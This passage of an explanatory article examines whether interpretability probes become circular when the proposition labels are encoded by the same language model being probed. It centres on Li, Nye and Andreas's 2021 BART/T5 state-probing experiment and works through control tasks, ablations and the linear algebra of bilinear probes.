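# Circularity when a probe's labels are encoded by the model being probed

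## What does it mean to represent a probe's labels with the model being probed?

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a neural network's internal activations while the network stays fixed. If the probe predicts well on examples outside its training set, the activations probably carry information about the property. Many probes choose from a short list of labels, such as "noun" and "verb". Others predict whether a statement is true in the situation a text describes, so researchers need a way to present the statement to the probe. One way is to write it as a sentence and use the network under study to turn that sentence into a vector. The same network then produces both the activations the probe receives and the vector it compares them with. This raises a concern about circularity, since the probe might score well because the activations and the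 vector come from the same network, and not because the activations contain the fact.

### Activations, probes and propositions

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it computes a long list of numbers for each token, called an activation. The layers mix in information from the surrounding text, so the activation at the word "door" can differ between a story in which someone locks the door and one in which someone opens it. The state vector is the activation, or the average of several activations, that a researcher gives to the probe.

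*Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) describes the usual procedure. Researchers take text samples that already have labels, run them through the model, record the activations at some layer, train a classifier to predict the labels from the activations, and test it on samples it has not seen. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) formalizes this with a model *f* that produces an intermediate representation *f_l(x)* of an input *x*, and a probe *g* that maps that representation to a property *z*. The score depends on the model, the probe and the datasets. This scheme does not separately specify how *z* is represented, and it hardly needs to for a part-of-speech tag, which is just a number.

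Statements about situations are less simple. After reading "You close the wooden door. You turn the old key in the lock," a reader knows that the door is locked, although the word "locked" never appears. A statement that can be true or false of a situation is a proposition, and this one can be written as locked(door). *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) uses propositions of this kind in its experiment on the models BART and T5, which set the pattern for self-encoded labels. A proposition is true if it holds in every situation compatible with the text, false if it holds in none, and unknown otherwise. After the two sentences about the door, locked(door) is true and eaten(apple) is unknown.

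### Why many propositions need many vectors

Even the simplest probe contains a vector for its proposition. A linear probe for locked(door) outputs "true" if the dot product of its learned weights *w* and the state vector *h* is high enough. The weights *w* are the probe's own representation of "the door is locked".

A researcher can cover more propositions by training more probes. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, using texts that put objects into seven numbered boxes and move them around. They trained 100 linear probes, one for each object, to choose among eight classes: the seven boxes and "not present". A second set of 100 probes predicted only whether each object was in the box the text had just asked about. Neither set took label text as input. For objects mentioned in the text, the first set stayed below 0.3 accuracy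 in CodeLlama-13B, while the second reached nearly 0.9.

This works for 100 objects that each appear often, but less well when there are many more propositions. A game with 20 objects, 10 properties and 5 relations between pairs of objects has 200 propositions about properties and 1,900 about relations. Many will be rare in the training data, and examples of "the key is in the chest" don't help train a separate probe for "the key is in the drawer".

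The alternative is a single probe with two inputs, the state vector *h* and a label vector *e* that represents the proposition. For instance, a bilinear probe computes *eᵀWh*, using the same learned matrix *W* for every proposition. The researcher then needs a way to produce *e* for each proposition.

### One label in three forms

For "the door is locked", there are three sources to choose from.

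- A symbolic label involves no language model. It can be a class index, say proposition 17 of 2,100, or a list of features. With the objects chest, door and key and the properties open and locked, locked(door) becomes [0, 1, 0, 0, 1]. Li and colleagues tried a list of this sort for a dataset about beakers of coloured liquid, where [0, 1, 0, 3, 0] meant that the second beaker held three units of red.
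- A frozen-external label comes from a different network, whose weights stay as they are. The researcher writes out "the door is locked", and that other network turns the sentence into a vector. *ParaScopes* (2025) has labels of this type: a linear map predicts, from the activations of Llama 3.2 3B, the vectors that a separate text encoder called SONAR assigns to paragraphs.
- A self-encoded label comes from the probed network itself. The same sentence goes through the network, and the researcher averages the activations of its tokens. In the notation of Li and colleagues, embed(φ) = mean(E(NL(φ))), where φ is the proposition, NL writes it as an English sentence and E is the network's encoder.

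### Queries and targets

A label vector can do two different jobs in a probe, and Li and colleagues used it for both.

In their text-game data, the label vector is a query. The probe takes the vector for "the door is locked" together with the state vector, computes a score for each of true, false and unknown, and returns the value with the highest score. That decision doesn't involve other propositions.

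In the beaker data, the label vector is a target. The probe transforms the state vector and takes the dot product of the result with the label vector for each of the beaker's possible final states. It marks the state with the highest dot product true and the others false, which works because a beaker can have only one final state. A target probe for the door would choose among "the door is open", "the door is closed" and "the door is locked".

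The label vectors can affect the score differently in the two designs. The probe chooses among targets, so their relative positions matter directly. If "closed" and "locked" have nearly the same vector, a small error in the transformed state swaps them. The probe does not choose among queries, but it can learn from the query alone that some propositions are nearly always false. It will then be right about "the door is edible" in nearly every story without using the state vector.

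### Where the truth value comes from

The vector that represents a proposition is distinct from the verdict that the proposition is true, and a language model can supply either.

Li and colleagues took the truth values for the beakers from existing annotations. Labeling the text game was harder because its simulator lists every true fact, including some that should count as unknown, such as what is in a kitchen the player has not yet entered. To identify these, the researchers trained a separate BART model on game transcripts to output the true and false propositions. They marked a proposition unknown when the model's confidence fell below a threshold, so the game's labels depended partly on a language model.

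Taking the answer key from another model carries a separate risk, because the probe's score then partly measures agreement with that model's judgments about what a player could infer. The suspicion of circularity is mainly about the vectors that represent the labels, and these can be chosen independently of the answer key. An experimenter could use self-encoded vectors with truth values from human annotators, or plain class indices with a model's answer key.

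### The charge as a testable claim

The network encodes the label "the door is locked" without the story. The resulting vector is the same whether the door in the story is locked or open, so it cannot reveal the answer for any particular story. If self-encoding raises the probe's score, it must do so less directly. For example, the network may encode the word "door" similarly in the story and in the label, or it may place labels with similar meanings close together, so that what the probe learns about one label helps it with another.

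If the charge of circularity is right, changing only the source of the label vectors, with the same state vectors, data and probe, will produce higher scores for self-encoded labels than for independent ones, for reasons other than what the state vectors contain. Inflation is the part of the score that comes from how the labels are represented.

The clause about reasons is the hard part, because a gap between two label types does not show which of them is the problem. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from speech models. It represents the same phonetic information either as a probability for every speech sound at each moment or as a mark on a single sound. The probabilities gave higher scores, both when the probe predicted the labels from the activations and when it predicted the activations from the labels. The paper links the gap in predicting activations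 to the information that the single mark leaves out. The gap alone does not show that the higher score is inflated. In the same way, a symbolic label for the door might do worse than a self-encoded one only because a linear probe cannot make good use of it.

Equal scores for the two label types would not fully rule out a problem with self-encoded labels either. A separate encoder has also learned from human text and may put "locked" near "closed" too, so both label types could benefit from the same pattern.

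### Double dipping is a different error

Neuroscientists already use the word "circular" for another fault. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) applies it to double dipping, in which researchers use the same data to select what to analyse and then to analyse the selection.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues' main example is also a decoding experiment. People in a brain scanner looked at pictures of objects while doing one of two judgment tasks. The analysts used all the data to select voxels (the small volumes of tissue that the scanner measures) that responded differently between conditions, and only then split the data into training and test halves. A simple classifier appeared to recover both the task and the type of object with more than 90% accuracy, but the same procedure gave equivalent results on random numbers. When the selection used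 independent data, accuracy fell to chance for the random numbers and for the task in the real data, and to about 75% for the type of object. Of 134 brain-imaging papers from 2008 that they checked, 42% contained at least one analysis with this kind of dependence.

Independent test data prevents double dipping but doesn't address a shared label source. Li and colleagues tested their probes on texts outside the training set, but "the door is locked" is represented by the same vector, from the same network, in new stories as in old ones.

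### What control tasks test

The best-known safeguard in probing has a similar gap. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) worried that a probe might learn the task on its own instead of revealing what the network had encoded. They added a control task with meaningless answers. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave each distinct word a random tag from the usual 45 and kept that tag wherever the word appeared, so a probe can do well only by memorising the pairings. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

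Probes with nearly the same accuracy on real tags can differ greatly in selectivity. On the first layer of ELMo, an earlier language model, a linear probe reached 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe could therefore have got much of its score on real tags by memorising words.

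Researchers still use control tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents them as a check on a probe's classification capacity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts them to hidden states from chains of reasoning. One control gives a random label to each position in the chain, and another shuffles the real labels within a position.

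Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that control tasks are unlike language and rather easy, because a word like "love" always has the same tag in the control but can be a noun or a verb in real text. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether random labels guarantee that only the probe can have learned them. Belinkov adds that the method suits properties of single words and that it is less clear how to extend it to whole sentences. That matters here because locked(door) is not a property of any one word.

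The main problem with using a control task for self-encoded labels is that it changes which answer goes with which input but keeps the same set of possible answers. In Hewitt and Liang's second experiment, the probe had to find, for each word, the word it depends on grammatically. Their bilinear probe compared the word's vector with the vectors of all the words in the sentence, so ELMo supplied the vectors for both the input and the possible answers. The probe scored 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on a control task in which a random rule attached each word to itself, the first word or the last word. Both scores used the same candidate vectors, so the difference between them cannot show how the probe would have done with candidate vectors from another source.

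When the model being probed encodes the labels, subtracting the control score could even mislead. Suppose the model places "the door is locked" near "the door is closed", and the probe scores higher because the two are often true together. Random truth values remove that pattern, so the gain appears in the real score but not in the control score. It therefore raises selectivity and is treated as something the probe found in the activations. Li and colleagues ran a check that they describe as analogous to a control task, in which the probe had to recover facts about one object, such as a chest, from mentions of another, such as a key. This changes the state vector but not the label vectors.

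## How did the 2021 state-probing experiment embed its propositions, and what did it find?

Li and colleagues presented their experiment in August 2021 at ACL-IJCNLP, a computational linguistics conference. It was a reply to Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who had argued a year earlier that language models cannot represent meaning because their training never exposes them to the world that the text is about. If a model keeps track of the situation in a text, a simple probe should be able to recover that situation from the model's activations.

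The researchers took their idea of a situation from dynamic semantics, a branch of linguistics that treats each sentence as an update to the set of situations that are still possible. Their example is the sentence "The only thing in the chest is an old key." It makes contains(chest, key) true and contains(chest, apple) false, although it doesn't mention an apple, and it leaves eaten(apple) unknown. The probe had to recover such updates one proposition at a time.

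### Beakers and rooms

The first dataset, Alchemy, describes seven beakers of coloured liquid. Each example opens with a sentence in a fixed form that lists what every beaker contains, followed by human-written instructions to drain, pour or mix. The dataset has 3,657 training examples and 245 for evaluation. The opening sentence and the instructions together determine the contents of every beaker, so no proposition is unknown.

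The second dataset comes from TextWorld, a program that generates text adventure games. Li and colleagues collected transcripts from three automatic players, one that played perfectly and two that mixed in random moves. They used 4,000 transcripts from 79 game worlds for training and 500 from 9 other worlds for evaluation. The rooms have the same layout in every world, but the objects are in different places. A player who has not explored the whole house cannot know everything about it, so a proposition can be "unknown".

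The 2021 experiment probed BART-base (139 million parameters) and T5-base (220 million). Both models have an encoder, which turns the input into one vector per token, and a decoder, which writes the output. The encoder reads in both directions, so the vector for a word in the first sentence can depend on an instruction in the last one.

Both models had already been pretrained on large collections of general text. The researchers then fine-tuned them on Alchemy or TextWorld. In Alchemy the models learned to predict the next instruction, and in TextWorld the next action and the game's response. Neither task included truth values for propositions. After fine-tuning, the researchers froze the encoder and trained the probe on its activations.

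### The three parts of the probe

The probe consists of a proposition embedder, a localizer and a classifier. For a text *x*, an encoder *E* and a proposition φ, Li and colleagues count φ as encoded if

cls(embed(φ), loc(φ, *E*(*x*))) = *I*(φ),

where *I*(φ) is the correct truth value after the text.

The embedder produces the self-encoded label vector, embed(φ) = mean(*E*(NL(φ))), where *E* is again the encoder being probed. In the lecture *Language Models as World Models*, Andreas (2024) initially described the proposition encoder as "some other language model". When an audience member asked about this, he said that the proposition encoder and the probed model "are actually the same model" in these experiments, but that one could also learn the encodings separately. He treated using the same model as an implementation choice that the method did not depend on.

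The localizer selects tokens from the story and averages their vectors to produce the state vector. In Alchemy, it takes the eight tokens that describe the beaker's initial contents. In TextWorld, it takes every mention of the object, or of both objects if the proposition is a relation.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained only the classifier, which combines the two vectors. It uses the same weights for every proposition. Both models' vectors have 768 entries, so the weight matrix *W* contains about 590,000 numbers in Alchemy and three times as many in TextWorld.

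### One beaker, step by step

In their slides, Li and colleagues give an example in which the third beaker starts with four units of blue liquid and the instruction is "Drain 2 from beaker 3." The correct final state is two units of blue, which the probe recovers.

1. The encoder processes the whole text, including the instruction, and outputs a vector for each token.
2. The localizer takes the vectors for "the third beaker has 4 blue" and the comma after it, and averages them. The result is the state vector *h*. The words at these positions give the old amount, so any information about the new amount must have come from the rest of the text through the encoder.
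3. The classifier transforms the state vector into *Wh* + *a*, where *a* is a learned offset.
4. The embedder writes a sentence for every state that the beaker could be in, such as "the third beaker has 2 blue" or "the third beaker has 4 blue". It encodes each sentence without the story and averages the token vectors.
5. The classifier takes the dot product of *Wh* + *a* with each of these label vectors. It marks the proposition with the largest dot product true and all the others false.

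The label vectors therefore serve as the probe's targets. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (Toshniwal, 2022) reused this setup and counted 210 possible states per beaker, so a random guess would be right less than 0.5% of the time. Many of the sentences describing these states differ by a single word. To get a "2 blue" beaker right, the transformed state vector must have a larger dot product with the average for "2 blue" than with the averages for "3 blue" and "4 blue".

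Some words in the opening description are more useful to the probe than others. When trained on single tokens, the BART probe got 58.5% of beakers right from "has" and 74.3% from the colour word, which is almost as many as it got from all eight tokens together. Tokens that described a different beaker gave much lower scores.

### A door in the text game

In TextWorld the label vector is a query. For locked(wooden door), the localizer averages all mentions of "wooden door" to get *h*, and the embedder encodes "the wooden door is locked" to get *e*. The classifier then computes

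*s* = *eᵀWh* + *b*.

*W* consists of three matrices, one each for true, false and unknown, so *s* contains three scores, and *b* adds a learned constant to each. The classifier returns the value with the highest score. It evaluates open(wooden door) separately, so the design allows it to mark the door both locked and open.

Relations, unlike properties, depend on the label vector to distinguish the order of two objects. The localizer averages the mentions of both objects together, so the state vector is the same for "the kitchen is east of the bedroom" and "the bedroom is east of the kitchen". The classifier can identify which of the two it is judging only from the label vector. The two label sentences contain the same words, so their vectors differ only because the encoder takes word order into account.

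The probe also did worst on directions between rooms. In Li and colleagues' error analysis of BART, the probe got 11.8% of these wrong, compared with 6.17% for "on", 1.20% for "in" and 0.47% for "locked". They suggest that the text states locations less explicitly, so working them out requires combining distant sentences. Label vectors that barely distinguish the two directions would produce the same kind of error, and the error rates alone don't show which explanation is right. If the second is right, self-encoding lowered the probe's score on these directions.

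### The main scores

The researchers report two measures, which the table gives as percentages. Entity exact match is the share of entities, or pairs of entities, for which the probe gets every proposition right. State exact match is the share of whole situations with no errors. The table also gives the scores when the researchers left out one stage of the model's training.

| Model | Alchemy, entity | Alchemy, state | TextWorld, entity | TextWorld, state |
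|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 75.0 | 7.6 | 95.2 | 48.7 |
| T5 | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| BART without fine-tuning | 69.3 | 1.1 | 91.1 | 23.2 |
| T5 without fine-tuning | 74.1 | 4.3 | 94.3 | 38.9 |
| Best model without pretraining | 62.8 | 1.5 | 81.2 | 14.4 |

The gap between the two measures is large mostly because one of them requires all seven beakers to be right. If a probe gets each beaker right 75% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all seven right about 13% of the time. The T5 probe's result is close to that figure, and the BART probe's is below it.

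The Alchemy entity scores look less impressive next to the 62.7% that Li and colleagues got by assuming that no beaker's contents ever change. Their error analysis of BART also shows that the probe did worse on beakers whose contents had changed, getting 44.6% of them wrong compared with 13.3% of the unchanged ones. Its error rate rose from 11.3% after one instruction to 33.4% after four. When the probe was wrong, it chose "empty" 63.2% of the time and the initial contents otherwise.

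A probe that often answers "empty" will be right about many drained beakers. Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, therefore excluded beakers that were unchanged or empty at the end, and found that the probe got only 3.1% of the rest right. The probe's 75% score on Alchemy is weak evidence that the activations contain the results of pouring and mixing, regardless of where the label vectors came from.

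The probe did better in TextWorld, especially on properties. With BART, it recovered all the properties in a situation 94.5% of the time, but all the relations only 49.6% of the time. Using only the last mention of each object raised state exact match from 48.7% to 55.1% for BART and from 53.8% to 58.6% for T5, as one would expect if later mentions carry more up-to-date information.

### What pretraining and fine-tuning contributed

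The researchers ran two ablations (reruns with one component removed) to find out which stage of training had put the information in the models. In the first, they probed the pretrained models without fine-tuning them on Alchemy or TextWorld. In the second, they trained models on the dataset without pretraining, trying a BART-like and a T5-like architecture, and reported the better result.

Li and colleagues concluded that pretraining and fine-tuning both help, but that pretraining appears to matter much more. The entity scores support this. Without fine-tuning, T5 lost only 1.4 points in Alchemy and 2.6 in TextWorld. Without pretraining, the best model fell to 62.8 in Alchemy, the same score as a baseline that assumes nothing changes, and to 81.2 in TextWorld. State exact match in Alchemy supports the conclusion less clearly, because BART fell from 7.6 to 1.1 without fine-tuning, slightly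 below the 1.5 of the best model without pretraining.

These ablations cannot show why the score fell. The embedder uses whichever encoder is being probed, so removing pretraining changes both the state vectors and the label vectors. An encoder trained only on game transcripts might fail to represent that the player has locked the door. Or it might represent this well but produce a poor vector for "the door is locked" when that sentence appears alone. The score would fall in both cases, but only the first would show that pretraining had taught the model to represent the situation.

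The effect of fine-tuning is ambiguous in the same way, because it may have improved the label vectors as well as the state vectors. In Alchemy, the label sentences have nearly the same form as the opening descriptions, such as "the third beaker has 4 blue", which the encoder processes in every fine-tuning example.

A cleaner test would change one encoder at a time, pairing label vectors from the fully trained BART with state vectors from a BART without pretraining, then doing the reverse. The probe's design allows this because *W* can learn to connect two different encoders. Li and colleagues varied only the labels in one Alchemy run, replacing the sentences with lists of features, but they did not combine label vectors from one trained encoder with state vectors from another.

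### A second loop in the answer key

The TextWorld experiment relied on a language model at a second point, where a BART labeller decided which propositions counted as unknown. The researchers first considered a fixed rule that a player knows about an object only after seeing or affecting it. They rejected this rule because the generated worlds resemble one another, so a model trained on many transcripts might correctly guess what is in a room the player has not entered.

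Li and colleagues used the labeller to decide which propositions count as unknown. They trained it on transcripts that they didn't use for the probe or the probed models. If a proposition is true in nearly all games with similar transcripts, the labeller's confidence should be high. If it is true in about half of them, the confidence should be low, and the proposition counts as unknown.

As a result, a proposition is labeled "unknown" in the data when a trained BART could not predict it confidently, whereas the formal definition depends only on what the text leaves open. A fact that follows from the transcript but that BART does not predict confidently would count as unknown, and a probe on another BART could then score well by failing to find it.

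Two findings suggest that this loop did not create the main result. T5 scored higher than BART on both TextWorld measures, so sharing the labeller's architecture gave BART no visible advantage, although T5 is also the larger model. The researchers also checked the probe's positive answers against the simulator's own list. On average, 95.1% of the propositions that the BART probe marked true were true in the game. That figure doesn't depend on the labeller, but guessing each object's most frequent state reached 88.3%.

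### Reading out or computing

The paper's central claim depends on the probe being too simple to work out the situation by itself. Li and colleagues expected it to be "*only* expressive enough to read out state information already computed" by the language model. They cite earlier work showing that a linear function of a sentence's grammatical form cannot express some judgments about its meaning. They also compared the trained models with versions that had random weights. Andreas likewise argued in his lecture that a deep network in place of *W* might learn to interpret the stories on its own, whereas a linear map can do little more than translate what is already there.

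The argument applies only to the classifier. The embedder is the model's whole encoder, a deep neural network, so the probe as a whole is not a linear function of the proposition. The embedder cannot compute what happened in the story because it never receives the story. But the trained encoder does supply the vectors the classifier uses to find the answer, and a linear map may succeed with those vectors and fail with others. The claim that the information is "linearly" readable is therefore relative to the choice of embedder.

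The linear probe can also miss information that is in the activations. The researchers trained a BART decoder to write out the complete final state from the same activations, and it got 53.5% of Alchemy states exactly right, compared with 7.55% for the linear probe. With a randomly initialized encoder, the decoder got none right. A decoder is powerful enough to do some of the inference itself, so the encoder may not have already computed all those states. Even so, the result shows that a low linear score is poor evidence that the information is absent. Li and colleagues accept this and say they cannot tell the probe's errors from the model's.

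Later work in Andreas's group gives a reason for using the model's own encoder. In experiments on facts about people and things, the researchers replaced the learned matrix *W* with the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. According to Andreas, this worked surprisingly well. The activation for "Sundar Pichai" looked roughly like a sum of the things the model had stored about him, including its encoding of "works for Google". Using the same model for both vectors is part of the hypothesis being tested here, because comparing them directly requires them to lie in the same space. A label from an unrelated encoder would fail without a learned map, even if the activation contained the fact.

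Li and colleagues tested whether the models use the information by swapping activations between two Alchemy texts, and found that the generated instructions changed accordingly. Toshniwal instead tested the unmodified model's own predictions. He fine-tuned BART in the same way and gave it 100 artificial examples, each with a list of possible next instructions, some of which could not be carried out. The model ranked a valid instruction first in 48% of cases, compared with about 46% for random choice. When he also trained the model to write out the beakers' contents, its score rose to as much as 74%. *Baked-in State Probing* (Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues, 2022) concludes that models trained on the text alone either do not capture the state of the world or do not use it.

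Belinda Li's 2023 thesis, *Measuring and Manipulating State Representations in Neural Language Models*, separates these two possibilities by distinguishing errors in inferring the state from errors in writing a sentence consistent with it. She found that extra training on explicit states could correct some of the inference errors. In some cases, 500 annotated states helped as much as 1,000 to 9,000 additional training texts.

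Newer language models may not compute the state the way the 2021 paper proposed. Tang and colleagues looked for intermediate states in CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B, for instance the contents of a box before the last object went in. If the models updated the box's contents step by step, earlier contents should be easiest to decode in earlier layers. They found no such order. They conclude that the models collect the relevant facts in parallel at the last word, once the text has identified the box in question.

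That result does not contradict the findings on BART and T5, whose encoders let a token's activation depend on later text as well. In CodeLlama and Llama, a token's activation can depend only on the text before it, so an instruction to drain a beaker cannot change the activations of the opening description. The Alchemy localizer reads the final state from the words that give the initial one, so in such a model it would get no information about the instruction.

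## When can the choice of label vectors change a probe's score?

A bilinear probe learns its matrix *W*, so it can often make up for a change of label vectors by learning a different *W*. The choice of label vectors affects the score only when no *W* can make up for the change, or when training biases the probe against a *W* that would. Linear algebra is enough to work out when this happens.

Let *E* be the matrix whose rows are the label vectors of *K* propositions. For a state vector *h* with *d* entries, the probe's *K* scores are the entries of *EWh*. Each row of the *K* × *d* matrix *A* = *EW* is the weight vector that the probe uses for one proposition, like the *w* in a separate linear probe for "the door is locked". The label vectors can change the scores only by changing which *A* the probe learns.

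### When all labels allow the same classifiers

Label vectors are linearly independent if none of them is a weighted sum of the others. In that case the probe can produce any *K*-by-*d* matrix *A*. It only has to learn

*W* = *Eᵀ*(*EEᵀ*)⁻¹*A*,

because multiplying this by *E* gives back *A*. Every source of linearly independent labels therefore offers the probe the same set of classifiers. This includes one-hot labels, where proposition 17 is a list of zeros with a one in the seventeenth place. With one-hot labels *E* is the identity matrix, and the bilinear probe amounts to *K* separate linear probes.

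Whatever label vectors *E* contains, *EW* is a *K*-by-*d* matrix that a one-hot probe could also have learned. If a probe with self-encoded labels and a one-hot probe both train until they fit the training data as well as they can, the self-encoded labels cannot beat the one-hot labels on those data, so any advantage has to appear on new examples.

A probe can also learn from the label alone that "the door is edible" is nearly always false. A one-hot probe can learn this too if its training data includes that proposition, by using whatever component the state vectors have in common. The shortcut therefore isn't specific to self-encoded labels, and it is a reason to compare any probe with a baseline that guesses the most frequent answer.

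### Sharing a coordinate system

One circularity worry is that the label and the story match too easily because the same direction in the network's activations stands for "locked" in both.

A probe that is free to learn *W* gains nothing when labels and states share coordinates. Suppose every label vector *e* becomes *Me* and every state vector *h* becomes *Nh*, where *M* and *N* are invertible matrices, such as rotations. The new scores, *eᵀMᵀW′Nh*, equal the old scores, *eᵀWh*, if the probe learns *W′* = (*Mᵀ*)⁻¹*WN*⁻¹. It can learn this *W′* whether *M* and *N* are the same or unrelated.

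Shared coordinates do help if *W* is fixed. Cosine similarity, for example, compares the directions of two vectors and has no learned parameters. If a label and a state both point along (1, 0), their cosine similarity is 1. Rotating only the label by 90 degrees reduces it to 0, although both vectors contain as much information as before. The experiments with an identity matrix that Andreas described also depend on shared coordinates. A probe restricted to a diagonal *W* would too, because it can rescale entries but not mix them.

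When a probe penalises a large *W*, stretching the label vectors changes the penalty, though rotating them does not. If one network's label vectors are ten times as long as another's, *W* can be a tenth of the size, which reduces a penalty on its squared entries to a hundredth. An experimenter who compares label sources should therefore bring the vectors to a common scale first, or the longer vectors will get a weaker penalty.

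### Similar labels favour similar classifiers

Researchers often penalise large weights or stop training early to keep a probe from fitting its training data too closely. *Zero-Shot Learning* (2017), a review of image recognition methods, describes five models that learn a linear map between images and label vectors. Three use early stopping and two use explicit penalties. Li and colleagues trained their probe for 20 epochs (passes through the data), which may or may not have been long enough for the effect of the label vectors to disappear.

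Both practices make some classifiers easier to reach than others. If the labels are linearly independent, the smallest *W* that yields the classifiers *A* is the one given above. The sum of its squared entries is

‖*W*‖² = tr(*Aᵀ*(*EEᵀ*)⁻¹*A*),

where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The label vectors appear only in *EEᵀ*, which lists the dot product of every pair of them. That list is the label geometry. If two networks produce label vectors with the same dot products, a probe with this penalty learns the same classifiers from either, even if only one of them is the network being probed.

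The formula is a standard result for methods that predict several outputs at once. The review *Kernels for Vector-Valued Functions* (2011) gives a general version that replaces *EEᵀ* with a matrix of similarities between outputs. This version uses a pseudoinverse, so it also covers labels that are linearly dependent. Ciliberto, Mroueh and colleagues (2015) connect the similarity matrix to labels in *Convex Learning of Multiple Tasks and their Structure*, where they point out that representing the outputs with a linear embedding is equivalent to choosing such a matrix.

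To see how strong the preference can be, take "the door is locked" and "the door is closed", and suppose their label vectors have length 1 and a dot product of 0.9. Suppose also that the probe needs a weight vector of length 1 for each. The formula gives these values for the squared size of *W*:

| Weight vectors for the two propositions | One-hot labels | Labels with dot product 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
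| Identical | 2 | 1.05 |
| Perpendicular | 2 | 10.5 |
| Opposite | 2 | 20 |

With one-hot labels, the penalty is the same in all three cases. With the similar labels, the penalty is 19 times as large for opposite weight vectors as for identical ones. A probe with a strong penalty will therefore treat "locked" and "closed" alike unless the training data clearly distinguish them.

Stopping training early has an effect in the same direction. One step of plain gradient descent on an example about "locked" changes the score for "closed" on the same state vector by 90% as much as it changes the score for "locked". With one-hot labels, the step doesn't change the score for "closed". Later examples about "closed" can correct the change, but part of it remains if there are few of them or training ends soon.

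Giving two propositions similar label vectors helps a probe if the propositions tend to be true together and hurts it otherwise. "The door is locked" and "the door is open" differ by one word, so an encoder may give them similar vectors, but a probe needs nearly opposite weights for them. Encoding the labels with the probed model would then lower the score.

The review also interprets the similarity matrix in Bayesian terms, as a prior assumption about how strongly the outputs are correlated. In its simplest example, every pair of outputs has the same correlation ω. At ω = 0 the method treats the outputs independently, and at ω = 1 it uses a single function for all of them. Choosing label vectors for a regularised probe amounts to making such an assumption. Like any prior, it matters most for propositions with little training data.

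The assumption can come from the training data instead of a language model. Ciliberto and colleagues propose a method that learns the similarity matrix and the classifiers together from that data. A probe built this way could share information between "locked" and "closed" without any encoder having processed the two sentences.

### Four labels with a built-in constraint

Labels that are not linearly independent restrict the probe more severely, since no amount of training can produce some classifiers. A small invented example shows how. A beaker holds one or two units of red or green liquid, and each label has four entries, for "one", "two", "red" and "green":

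- 1-red = (1, 0, 1, 0)
- 1-green = (1, 0, 0, 1)
- 2-red = (0, 1, 1, 0)
- 2-green = (0, 1, 0, 1)

Adding 1-red and 2-green gives (1, 1, 1, 1), and so does adding 1-green and 2-red. The scores are dot products with the same vector *Wh*, so for every *W* and every state vector

*s*(1-red) + *s*(2-green) = *s*(1-green) + *s*(2-red).

Each score is the sum of a part for the amount and a part for the colour, so the probe can't score red above green when the amount is one and green above red when the amount is two. If a state vector left open whether the beaker held one red or two green, the probe could not rank both of those options above one green and two red.

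The constraint can cost accuracy even if every beaker has a definite content. Suppose the state vectors have two entries and lie at these points:

- one red at (1, 0)
- one green at (−1, 0)
- two red at (0, 1)
- two green at (0, −1)

A one-hot probe gets all four right by using each point as the weight vector for its own label, so the correct label scores 1 and the others score 0 or −1. With the four-entry labels, the highest total always combines the best amount with the best colour, so the probe has to get the amount right independently of the colour. That requires a straight line that separates (1, 0) and (−1, 0) from (0, 1) and (0, −1), and no such line exists. The probe therefore gets at most three of the four right, even with a learned offset. The state vectors contain the same information in both cases, so the drop from 100% to 75% comes only from the labels.

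The same constraint lets the probe decode a label it has never trained on. Suppose the training data include 1-red, 1-green and 2-red, but 2-green never appears, either as a correct label or as a candidate to reject. If the trained labels score −1, 1 and 1 for a new beaker, the identity gives 2-green a score of 1 + 1 − (−1) = 3, the highest of the four. The probe therefore outputs "two green", because with this beaker's state vector, changing "one" to "two" raises the score by 2, and so does changing "red" to "green".

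This is impossible with one-hot labels, because the weights for 2-green form a separate row of *W* that no training example affects. If the probe has a penalty on *W*, that row shrinks to zero. Otherwise, it keeps its random initial values.

Whether the success on 2-green is inflated depends on the claim it is used to support. The probe can succeed only if the state vector carries the amount and the colour in readable form, but with one-hot labels the same state vectors would have given a score no better than a guess. The success supports the claim that the activations encode amount and colour, but it is no evidence that they contain a separate representation of "two green", since the labels allow only answers built from the two parts.

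Real sentence vectors probably fall between the two kinds of label. If every word had the same vector in every sentence, averaging the word vectors would satisfy the identity exactly. The averages for "the third beaker has 1 red" and "the third beaker has 2 green" would have the same sum as the averages for the sentences with "1 green" and "2 red". But an encoder adjusts each word's vector to its neighbours, which can give a combination such as "2 green" a component of its own.

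Even a small component of this kind makes the labels linearly independent, so the probe can in principle learn any classifiers, though the norm penalty may still favor some over others. Suppose each of the four labels gets an extra entry of its own with the value 0.1. By the norm formula, the penalty is then about 200 times as large for weights that break the identity as for equally large weights that separate the two amounts.

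The extra component makes no difference for combinations outside the training data. *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (2024) proves a theorem about kernel models, including regularised linear models, whose inputs consist of parts. If two parts occurred together in training, the output can include a term for that pair, but for a new pair it is always a sum of one term for each part. The theorem is about inputs, but the same algebra applies to the labels of a bilinear probe, because the weight vector for a proposition is a linear function of its label.

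### How many labels fit in 768 dimensions?

A set of label vectors can be linearly independent only if the number of vectors is no greater than their dimension, which is 768 for BART-base and T5-base.

Alchemy, part of Stanford NLP's *SCONE Sequential CONtext-dependent Execution dataset*, has seven beakers that each hold up to four units of liquid. Suhr and Artzi report in *Situated Mapping of Sequential Instructions to Actions with Single-step Reward Observation* that there are six possible colours and that a beaker can hold a mixture. If the order of the units doesn't matter, there is 1 way to fill a beaker with zero units, 6 with one, 21 with two, 56 with three and 126 with four. These add up to 210, the number of states per beaker that Toshniwal and colleagues report.

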